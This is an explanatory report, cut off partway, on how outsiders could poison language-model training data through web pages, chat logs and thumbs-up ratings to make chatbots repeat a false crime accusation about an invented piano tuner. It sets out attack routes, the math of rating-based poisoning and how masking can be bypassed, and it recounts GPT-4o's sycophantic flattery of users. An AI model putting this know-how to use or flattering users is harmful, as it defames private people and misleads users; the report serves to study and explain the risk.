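# Planting false claims about specific people through the chats, ratings and web pages that language models are trained on

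## What it means to plant a claim in a model

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. It learns facts from text that its developer trains it on. Much of that text comes from the open web and some comes from the chatbot's users, so outsiders write a good part of it. Planting a claim means deliberately putting a false statement into the training material in the hope that the chatbot will repeat it to people who don't know where it came from. Security researchers call the general technique data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding chosen material to its training data. When the target is a specific person, one question is whether someone can make a chatbot tell strangers that this person committed a crime they did not commit.

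In an invented case, Odile Varnham tunes pianos in a small town. Her name appears on the web in three places: a list of local tradespeople, a newspaper caption about a school concert, and the results of a county chess league. Someone with a grudge wants chatbots to state that a court convicted her in 2019 of stealing from a children's hospice. The claim is false, and nobody has ever accused her of anything.

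A false theft conviction planted about a national politician would have to compete with thousands of articles about the politician's career that never mention it. Journalists and party staff also have good reason to check what chatbots say about politicians. Varnham has neither protection, but her obscurity also makes the attack harder. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures, and the company trains its models to avoid requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. Varnham appears only three times, so a chatbot may well have no answer to a question about her, and the attacker has to teach the model that she exists as well as what she supposedly did.

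### Where a model keeps a fact

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the basic exercise described in OpenAI's explainer, the model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", and predicts the next word. Early predictions are close to random. After each attempt, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the words that actually follow more probable.

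Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The model learns facts as a by-product. If many sentences name Oslo as the capital of Norway, "Oslo" becomes the probable next word after "the capital of Norway is". In the same way, if many sentences accuse Odile Varnham of stealing a particular thing, that thing becomes the probable continuation of "Odile Varnham stole". Nothing in the exercise itself checks whether a sentence is true.

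Pretraining makes a model good at predicting text but leaves it a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with good answers. Preference tuning is fine-tuning based on ratings. People or other programs mark answers as good or bad, and training makes the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. These ratings can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers.

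Live search works differently because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The chatbot's software looks up web pages while the user waits and adds their text to the question, and the model answers from both. If the owner takes down a page containing a false claim, its influence fades once search engines drop it, whereas a claim in the weights stays until the developer trains it away or replaces the model. A claim also takes longer to reach the weights. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its model Claude Fable 5.1, so a page about Varnham published that July could only enter the weights of a later model.

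### Three ways in

An outsider can try to reach the weights through ratings, through the text of chats, or through web pages.

Ratings give an attacker the least control over wording. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary user's powers, who chooses the prompt and the rating while the model writes the answer. This attacker cannot submit the sentence about the hospice directly. The model has to produce it before the attacker can reward it with a rating.

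Users can word a claim however they like in a chat, and developers store conversation logs and train on some of them. How much a user's accusation affects the model depends on how the developer turns logs into training examples. If an example trains the model to imitate the chatbot's half of a conversation, an accusation in the user's half has little effect.

Web pages give an attacker the most control. An attacker can write a whole page or add a comment to someone else's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections because these let strangers put text on sites they do not own.

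The routes also enter training at different stages. A web page usually enters at pretraining, so a claim planted there has to survive all the later training. Ratings and chats tend to enter late, when less training remains, though the developer will go on tuning the model or build a new one.

### Five things that all have to happen

Whatever the route, the accusation reaches a stranger only if five steps all succeed. The chances below are invented round numbers, chosen to be moderate.

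| Step | What has to happen to the claim about Varnham | Chance at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | The developer gathers the page, chat or rating that carries it | 50% | 50% |
| Survives filtering | Filters for spam, duplicates and personal data let it through | 40% | 20% |
| Learned | Training shifts the weights enough to tie her name to the theft | 50% | 10% |
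| Survives later training | Fine-tuning and preference tuning leave that tie in place | 40% | 4% |
| Surfaces | An ordinary question about her brings it out | 50% | 2% |

Each step has at least a 40% chance of success, but the chance of getting through all of them is one in fifty. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one counts just the cases that got through the earlier steps. The 40% for later training, for instance, has to describe claims that the model did learn. Multiplying figures from unrelated experiments, which use different models and different kinds of claims, gives a number that means very little.

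Graf and colleagues applied this rule to comments on web pages, with measured values for the early part of the chain:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment, given that) × P(filters keep the page, given both)

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In a simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of one openly documented training set. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, or one in 750. But the 3.4% describes web pages at large, so it doesn't apply to someone who posts only on pages with comment sections. For that person, the other two rates give about 4%. This figure assumes that the crawler visits the page and that the site accepts the post. It also comes from one set of filters, and a commercial developer may use different ones.

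The attacker can improve these odds by publishing more pages. Suppose ten pages about Varnham each have the table's 20% chance of reaching the training set, independently of one another. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, which raises the final figure from 2% to about 9%. If the last three chances stayed fixed, more pages could raise it no higher than 10%. Those chances would probably change, though, because extra copies also make a claim easier to learn. However, ten near-identical pages are hardly independent, since one filter may remove them all.

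The last two steps in the chain are separate because planting can fail at either one. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, the highest dose they tried raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the rise to 2.6 points. A claim can also fail to surface even when training has clearly changed the model. Hillel and colleagues used poisoned ratings to teach a model about an animal that does not exist. Offered a choice between a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. At the same dose, it went back to its old answers when the question was open, as a stranger's question about a person would be if they asked "Who is Odile Varnham?"

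### Claims that need a trigger

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger, usually an odd word or phrase, appears in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. The models behaved normally without the trigger, which is why routine testing can miss a backdoor.

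A trigger is no use to someone who wants to ruin Varnham's name, because a school that is thinking of hiring her will not type it. Her attacker needs what *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls belief manipulation, the only one of the four attacks tested in the paper that had no trigger. The paper's examples were bland, such as a preference for one brand of printer or a mistake about which river is longer, but the effect reaches every user who raises the subject. The figure of 250 documents does not directly apply to Varnham's case, because learning to produce gibberish on cue is very different from learning a claim about a person.

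*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) shows more clearly how readily a claim can surface without a trigger. The researchers trained a model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Of those 15 answers, 13 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than an outsider could expect to supply to a commercial model, and they concerned a famous event rather than a named individual.

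Varnham's case resembles a backdoor in one way, because her name is so rare that it acts a little like a trigger. A developer's standard tests never include questions about her, so a model could have learned the accusation and still pass all of them.

### False accusations with other causes

Chatbots already produce false accusations that no one planted. In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The answer also included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the digital-rights group that filed a complaint for him.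 By November 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 had covered five disputes abroad over crimes or lawsuits that AI systems had allegedly invented, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026).

Both noyb and the BBC treat the story about Holmen as a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up without anyone having taught it, and neither suggests that anyone planted it. A model writes by choosing probable words, and after a little-known name those words can form a crime report. Hallucinations often change from one attempt to the next because chatbots choose their words with some randomness. When Holmen entered his brother's name on the same day, noyb told the BBC, ChatGPT produced several different stories, all wrong. A claim that the model has learned well should come back in much the same form each time. Consistency is only a clue, though, because a model can repeat the same hallucination, and a weakly learned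 claim can appear in some answers and not others.

A false answer may also come from live search. Tian and Rizoiu recount that in November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web sources. The fault lay in the choice of sources and required no retraining. Search can also hide what the weights contain. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to look people up online, but noyb warns that the false data may remain inside the model. If the claim was a hallucination, the model may never have stored it, and outsiders have no way to check.

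Chat memory can make a claim seem planted in a model when it isn't. Some chatbots save notes from a user's conversations and supply them to the model in that user's later chats. If Varnham's enemy types the accusation on Monday and the chatbot repeats it to him on Friday, it is probably drawing on a note from his own chat, which other users' chatbots don't have. A fairer test is to ask a plain question several times from a fresh account, with memory and search switched off. If the model makes the accusation consistently, that would suggest the accusation is in the weights. It wouldn't prove that anyone planted it, because the model might have learned an honest mistake or an old rumour from the web.

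### Who might try

The simplest attacker is one user with a grudge and an ordinary account. This user controls what they type into chats and how they rate the responses, but not whether the developer trains on any of it, how much feedback from other people is included, or when the next round of training happens.

A group or one person with many accounts can repeat a false claim more often and make a private grudge look like the independent opinion of many users. Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to the operator of a social-media botnet, who controls many accounts but can use only the same public pages as everyone else. The extra accounts give the attacker no new powers over the model, and they leave patterns that a developer can look for, such as similar wording and bursts of activity around one rare name.

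A campaign that publishes pages decides their exact wording, the number of copies and the publication date. It can also test its text with publicly available filters before publishing. It does not choose which pages a crawler visits. Anthropic's crawler obeys site owners' instructions to stay out and does not enter pages that require a password or sign-in, so an accusation in a closed group would not reach the company that way. The campaign also does not know the model's design or control the order in which its pages are used in training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker had no influence over the later tuning either.

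Contractors who write fine-tuning examples for a developer would have a far more direct route, and Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate them, but those attackers would be insiders. An outsider, even one with a thousand accounts, controls only the first step and has to wait for the rest to happen, including the last, when somebody asks the model about Odile Varnham.

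## How conversations and ratings become training data

Suppose the man with a grudge against Odile Varnham falsely tells a chatbot that a court convicted her of stealing from a children's hospice. He asks for help with a letter warning parents at a school where she tunes the pianos. The accusation is now stored in a conversation log on the developer's servers. Whether it affects a model depends first on the developer's policy, and then on which part of the log, if any, is used for training.

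### What the policies allow

OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google trains on chats with its Gemini chatbot while a setting called Keep activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on chats if the user has chosen to allow it, although it may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team.

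Microsoft trains on chats with its Copilot assistant unless the user opts out or belongs to an excluded group, such as under-18s, people who haven't signed in, and users in a few countries including Brazil and South Korea. xAI (2025) also provides an opt-out setting for its chatbot Grok, but not to people in some regions outside the EU and UK who use it without logging in.

Meta's training data includes people's interactions with its AI features, and its page on the subject describes no opt-out. Cole reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026) that people in the EU and UK can object to certain uses of their information under Meta's new terms. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Americans have no standard legal right to do the same.

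| Developer | Trains on chats from personal accounts | How long it keeps chats | What a rating can send in after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | No period given on its training page | The whole conversation |
| Google | While Keep activity is on | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years after human review | The rating and the last 24 hours of chats |
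| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Five years with permission, 30 days without | The whole conversation, kept for up to five years |
| Microsoft | Unless the user opts out or is in an excluded group | 18 months | Not covered in its opt-out instructions |
| xAI | Unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | The feedback; for Grok on X, the whole conversation |
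| Meta | Yes | No period given on its training-data page | Not covered on its training-data page |

The retention periods for Anthropic come from Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*.

Rating an answer can allow a company to train on a conversation even if the user has opted out. If a ChatGPT user who has switched training off clicks thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. X, the social network on which Grok also runs, warns that ratings can have the same effect there and recommends that people who object give none. Google's rule covers the last 24 hours of chats, so it can include conversations the user didn't rate. Anthropic may also train on feedback after separating it from the user's ID, and its page makes no exception for people who have declined training. Microsoft's opt-out instructions don't mention ratings, but according to its *Transparency and Control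 in Consumer Data Use*, its models can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections in aggregate.

AI companies mostly don't train on chats from business accounts. OpenAI does not train on them by default, xAI excludes them, and Microsoft excludes anyone signed in with a work account. Anthropic may train on a commercial customer's chats if the customer sends feedback or otherwise agrees, according to its *Is my data used for training?*. Google applies separate terms to work and school accounts. Meta, by contrast, tells customers who exchange messages with a business through its AI that it may use those messages.

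People read some of these chats. Google sends a subset to reviewers, who judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Microsoft also uses human review and does not let users opt out of it. At xAI, a limited number of staff may read chats to improve the model. OpenAI gives authorized staff access for the same purpose unless the user has opted out, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. A reviewer who read the chat about Varnham might notice that it accuses a private person of a crime, but someone checking the quality of a letter has no particular reason to look up whether the conviction happened.

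None of the settings protects Varnham, because they let users withhold only their own chats and the chats that could hurt her belong to other people. Anyone trying to plant a claim will leave training switched on. Facebook's privacy policy is unusually direct about this kind of information. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that a December 2025 revision covered what people tell Meta's AI about other users.

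A user who regrets the accusation also cannot reliably withdraw it. Anthropic stops using a user's stored chats in future training runs once the user turns off the model improvement setting, but the data stays in runs that have already started and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*. At Google, deleting a chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has already seen.

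### The Stanford comparison

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include xAI. The researchers wrote a set of questions about data collection and use, based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and used them to assess each company's privacy policy and related documents.

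All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The six include Anthropic, even though it describes training as something users choose to allow. But when Anthropic asked existing users to decide in August 2025, the switch in its notice was already on, so a user who clicked "accept" without changing it had agreed to training.

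The study can't establish how many chats companies actually train on. The researchers examined policies, which state what a company reserves the right to do, and had no access to the training data. Their finding that policies often lacked essential information therefore matters as much here as their finding about defaults.

### One chat, five possible uses

"Training on a chat" can mean several different things, and the accusation against Varnham fares differently in each.

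The developer could train the model to predict every word of the transcript, including the user's, just as it does with web pages in pretraining. This is the most direct way for an accusation typed by a user to influence the model's weights.

More commonly in fine-tuning, a chat becomes a request paired with an answer to imitate, which may not be the answer the user received. Google's reviewers, for example, suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. If the chatbot wrote the letter as asked, a reviewer might fix its tone but leave the conviction in. A more cautious reviewer would remove the conviction, and the example would then teach the model to avoid repeating such claims.

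Preference tuning often uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with one marked as better. A thumbs-up covers only one answer, so the developer has to find or generate a second to make a pair. What the model learns depends on how the two answers differ. If only the preferred answer repeats a false accusation, training rewards repeating it. If both answers repeat it and the preferred one is more polite, the model mostly learns to be polite.

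Ratings can also train a reward model, a separate program that learns to predict which answers people will like. In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to match people's stated preferences. The developer then tunes the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Here the chatbot never trains directly on the text about Varnham. That text can affect the chatbot only by changing how the reward model scores other answers, and one rated letter is more likely to change the scores for a general quality, such as confidence, than to teach the model anything about a piano tuner.

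Finally, the developer may keep the chat to test models, which is called evaluation. The letter request might help the developer check whether a new version writes better letters than the old one. Test results can influence which version the developer releases, but the test itself does not adjust the weights towards the accusation.

### Why typing a falsehood is often not enough

In fine-tuning, developers commonly train a model only on the assistant's words, a technique called masking. The model still reads the user's message, but the training program ignores how well it predicted that message. In symbols, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

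loss = −Σ mₜ · ln p(wordₜ | everything before it)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and *m* is 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the user's. (In practice models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Suppose the user types that a court convicted Odile Varnham of stealing, and the model had given "stealing" a probability of one in a thousand. Without masking, that word adds about 6.9 to the loss, and training pushes its probability up. Masking multiplies that 6.9 by zero, so the word adds nothing to the loss. The model still learns something about how to reply to a user who has just made an accusation. But a stranger who asks "Who is Odile Varnham?" hasn't made an accusation, so the claim is unlikely to come up.

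The protection weakens when the assistant repeats the claim. If the assistant's letter to parents states that a court convicted Varnham, the mask does not cover those words. They probably still teach the model less than the same sentence on a web page would, because the model can copy the accusation from the user's message. If it gives the repeated word a probability of 90%, that word adds only about 0.1 to the loss, so training on it changes the model little. This difference disappears if the developer cuts the user's message from the conversation but keeps the letter, because the model then has nothing to copy.

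Masking is optional, and a developer that trains on whole transcripts as ordinary text gets no benefit from it. Microsoft says its models can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations, which is a hint that users' own wording matters. Some of those phrases could come from the assistant's replies, so the remark doesn't settle whether Microsoft trains on users' messages, but it fits poorly with the idea that nothing a user types can have any effect.

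Publishing a conversation bypasses masking. Grok users can create a public link to a conversation, and xAI warns that search engines may index the link if someone posts it publicly. A crawler gathering text for another company's model could collect the conversation as a web page, with the user's accusation and the assistant's reply in the same block of text. The user's training setting on Grok does not affect what that company does. Revoking the link stops later visits but does not remove copies that crawlers have already made.

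X may share its users' public posts and Grok conversations with xAI for training. An accusation that a user posts publicly can therefore enter the training data even if Grok never replies to it.

### Learning from what users say next

Most users never click a rating button, but many reply to a disappointing answer by correcting a date, asking for something shorter or complaining that the chatbot missed the point. Researchers have developed ways to use these replies in training, which matters for planted claims because it lets users' words influence what the chatbot learns to say.

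In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, described two methods for turning conversations into training data. They used WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. In the first method, a model rewrites an answer that the user was unhappy with, using the user's follow-up as a guide. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. In the second method, which doesn't require a complaint, the model writes several answers to a request, and a reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's earlier conversations. Both methods improved personalization and instruction following.

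The first method shows how an accusation could get past the mask. If the chatbot describes Varnham as a piano tuner, a user might object that it left out her conviction. A rewrite that accepts the objection will include the conviction, and the training program will treat that version as preferred. The falsehood the user supplied is now in the assistant's words. Jin and colleagues did not test false accusations, so their results don't show how often a model would accept one. Their methods also tie preferences to a description of the individual user, which could keep some of what the model learns from affecting its answers to other users.

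Self-distillation from user interactions, a method published in March 2026, needs no separate rewrite. It relies on the fact that a model often does better once it has seen the user's follow-up. The training program calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its answer if it had already seen the follow-up, then adjusts the weights to bring the word's original probability closer to that figure.

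For example, suppose the model answers that Varnham has no criminal record, having given the word "no" a probability of 60%, and the user insists that she does have one. If seeing this reply would have lowered the probability to 20%, training pushes the ordinary model from 60% towards 20%, even though future users will not have made the same objection. A model that gives little weight to unsupported accusations would shift less, perhaps not at all. The method therefore passes on the user's claim only to the extent that the claim shifts the model's predictions during the chat.

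Both methods come from published research. The six developers do not disclose whether they use anything similar on their own logs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence about ratings is better because OpenAI has publicly explained how they helped make a widely used model worse. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

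In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, it explained that it tunes its models with several reward signals at once and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

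OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The episode is good evidence that ordinary users' clicks have entered the training of a deployed model and influenced how it behaved for everyone. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed, because the same update included newer data and changes to the use of memory, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects. The change also concerned the model's manner, and a great many users' ratings leaned the same way without coordination. A lone user with a grudge would not have that many others rating the same way. Teaching a model a false fact through ratings is also a different task, which Hillel and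 colleagues tested directly.

### What developers do not disclose

The policies say that a chat may enter training, but not what happens to it afterwards. OpenAI's outline of how it develops its models names the main stages and notes that different types of information may serve different purposes at each, but it does not say which stage a given chat would enter. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found a similar gap at xAI, judging that the company gave some information about the role of user data in training but did not directly answer the researchers' question.

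The developers do not publish the details that matter most for the chat about Varnham. They don't disclose what share of eligible chats they select, or whether a rated chat is more likely to be selected. They also don't disclose whether they mask users' words in every kind of training, how much weight ratings carry against other reward signals, or how many months pass between a conversation and the first model trained on it. Meta describes its collection as continuous, with no single window of dates.

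Graf and colleagues could estimate the odds that a comment on a web page would end up in training data because the builders of at least one training set had documented their filters. Nobody outside the companies can make that estimate for a chat. Varnham's enemy therefore can't tell whether his accusation has any real chance of reaching a model, and Varnham couldn't tell either if she found out about it.

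## Planting a claim through ratings

Even if a developer trains on ratings from the man with a grudge against Odile Varnham, he can reward only what the chatbot has written. Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research found a way around this restriction, in a paper first posted in July 2025 and later revised. They made a model write the attacker's sentence and showed that rewarding it can change which of two statements the model favours. This challenged a common view among researchers that preference tuning changes a model's tone and manners but not its factual knowledge. Both the restriction and that view had made ratings look like a fairly safe source of training data. The paper's evidence that an ordinary user would ever read the false claim is much weaker.

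### Earlier attacks assumed more access

Preference data consists of answers and people's judgements of them. In most earlier studies, the attacker can tamper with one or the other directly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes attackers who flip judgements in an existing dataset from attackers who add new pairs of answers.

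*RLHFPoison* (2023) is an early example of flipping. Its attack made a model's answers much longer in certain situations, according to a summary in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026). Flipping requires changing other people's ratings, which a chatbot user can't do. The results are also hard to steer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that corrupted preferences affect a model less directly and less predictably than corrupted numerical rewards.

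*Best-of-Venom* (2024) comes closer to an attack on someone's reputation. Its attacker writes answers that mention a chosen target in a favourable or unfavourable tone, marks them as preferred, and adds them to the data that trains the reward model. The target could in principle be a person, although teaching a model to be negative about someone is different from teaching it that a court convicted them. *PoisonBench* (2024) also tested whether poisoned pairs could make models include chosen content in their answers. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, so each doubling of the rate would add about the same amount. In another test, which tried to make models behave worse, a training method designed to tolerate noisy ratings was more vulnerable.

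The nearest precedent for an attacker with only a user's powers is *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), in which malicious users supplied only prompts. When 1% of the training prompts were malicious, the model's toxicity up to doubled in the presence of a chosen trigger word, but the attack didn't teach the model a fact. More recent work also studies stronger attackers. *DPOison-VL* (October 2026) studies attacks on models that handle both images and text, by an attacker who knows the target model and contributes whole preference pairs.

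### Getting the model to write the sentence

In the study by Hilel and colleagues, the attacker gives the model an ordinary statement and a false one, and asks it to write one of them at random. The attacker clicks thumbs-up if the model writes the false statement, and can click thumbs-down if it writes the other. In a second version, the request also includes a plain question that another user might ask, so that training links the false statement to that question.

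The chatbot then writes the accusation itself, so masking the user's words doesn't keep it out of training.

The attack works only if the model writes the false sentence the attacker requests. On a 2026 workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues reported the chance of this as 68% for Zephyr-7B, 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 43% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The false claims they tested were about invented animals, financial news and computer code. A chatbot might be much less likely to write that a named private person is a thief, which the study didn't test.

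### What a rating does to the weights

Most of the experiments used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO trains a model on single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between two answers. In the paper's tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO did as well as or better than a leading comparison-based method.

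KTO starts by freezing a copy of the model, called the reference model. For each rated answer it measures how far training has moved the answer's probability away from the reference:

r = ln(probability now / probability in the reference model)

If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is about 0.69. If nothing has changed, r is zero. In the version that Hilel and colleagues used, training tries to reduce

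KTO loss = average of 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) is the S-shaped curve used earlier to turn reward scores into a predicted preference. The setting β, 0.1 in these experiments, controls how closely the model stays to its reference. The term *z* measures how far the model has drifted from the reference across its answers, so a rise in one answer's probability counts only to the extent that it exceeds this general drift.

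When training starts, *r* and *z* are both zero and the loss on every example is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an answer with a thumbs-up, the loss on that answer falls to about 0.483, ignoring any change in *z*. Doubling the probability of an answer with a thumbs-down would raise its loss to about 0.517. Because training lowers the loss, it makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

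The leading method that learns from comparisons is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train a chatbot on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. Using the same *r*, calculated once for each answer in a pair, the formula is

DPO loss = average of −ln σ(β × r_preferred − β × r_rejected)

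This loss starts at about 0.693 for every pair. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's brings it down to about 0.626. DPO widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, measured against where each one started. It pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Why an even chance gives the strongest push

Hilel and colleagues aimed for a false sentence that the model would write about half the time. The comparison with the reference model can't explain this choice on its own. The model and its reference are identical when training starts, so *r* is zero for every answer, whether the model writes it half the time or once in a million.

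The formula for KTO's push shows the same thing. If *u* stands for everything inside the σ, each rating pushes on the logarithm of an answer's probability with strength

β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u))

The strength starts at 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025, for every answer. A sentence that begins at 50% can at most double in probability, so *r* never exceeds 0.69. If we again ignore *z*, the strength for that sentence stays within about 0.1% of its starting value.

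The advantage of an even chance comes from how often the model writes the sentence and how much room its probability has to grow. Suppose the model can give only two answers, the false sentence with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*. Inside the model each answer has a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. A thumbs-up on the false sentence raises its score in proportion to 1 − *p*, because a sentence that is already nearly certain has little left to gain. But the attacker gets to click thumbs-up only when the false sentence appears, which happens in a fraction *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

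p × (1 − p)

Downvoting the true sentence helps the attacker as much as upvoting the false one. The true sentence appears in a fraction 1 − *p* of attempts, and each thumbs-down raises the false sentence's relative score in proportion to *p*. Using both buttons doubles the total effect, and the same value of *p* still works best.

| Case | Chance of the false sentence, p | Average push, p(1 − p) |
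|---|---|---|
| The model almost never writes it | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| GPT-5 on the researchers' poster | 0.43 | 0.245 |
| An exactly even chance | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Zephyr-7B on the poster | 0.68 | 0.218 |
| The model almost always writes it | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

One attempt with an even chance of getting the chatbot to make the claim is worth about 25 attempts with a 1% chance. If a chatbot refused 99 times out of 100 to accuse Varnham of theft, the attack would lose most of its effect even before any filtering of the data.

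The same arithmetic appears in research on teaching models to reason. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves the two-answer case, and *Prompt replay* (2026) also concludes that the signal peaks when a model gets a problem right half the time and vanishes as its success rate approaches zero or 100%. In that research, developers use the result to pick problems of medium difficulty.

The formula has two limits. It measures the push per attempt, but a patient attacker could keep trying until a rare sentence appeared. A thumbs-up on a sentence with a 1% chance of appearing pushes its score about twice as hard as a thumbs-up on a sentence with a 50% chance, although getting the rarer sentence would take a hundred attempts on average. The formula also describes only what happens when someone sends the attacker's request again. A stranger will just ask who Varnham is, without supplying two statements to choose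 from. Only an experiment can show whether what the model learned carries over to that question.

### Choosing between two statements

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. They also tested the attack on Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' ratings, and 200 were poisoned. The poisoned answers described an invented animal, such as the "wag", which supposedly lives in the African jungle.

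After training, the researchers gave the model a false statement and an ordinary one and checked which it assigned a higher probability. For comparison, they tested an attacker who could write the false answers directly into the training set.

| Attack | How often the model favoured the false statement |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Random choice between two statements | 51% |
| Random choice, with the plain question added | 65% |
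| Writing the training examples directly | 97% |

Adding the plain question made a clear difference, as the researchers expected. The 97% result also shows that preference tuning can teach new facts if the attacker has enough control, which counts against the view that it only affects style. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a developer relying only on such a test would have noticed nothing.

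These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a model with no preference between the two options would score 50%. The 51% result means that training removed a strong preference for the ordinary statement, but it doesn't show that the model came to believe in the animal. The 65% result is better evidence of that, at 15 points above chance.

The test also reveals little about what the model would write unprompted, because it only compares the probabilities of two prewritten sentences. If the false sentence had a chance of one in a million and the ordinary one had one in two million, the test would count that as a success for the attacker, even though the model would almost never write either. The paper's appendix describes separate training and test material, but it also lists one file of invented facts that was used for both, so some of the attacker's successes may be partly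 due to wording that was familiar from training.

The figures were higher when the researchers planted four false news items about the real world, including an emergency rise in US interest rates and a jump in unemployment to 10.4%. The model's preference for the false versions rose from 34% to 80.7% according to the revised paper, or to 86.7% according to the researchers' poster. Hilel and colleagues attribute the high starting figure partly to Zephyr-7B's small size and tendency to hallucinate.

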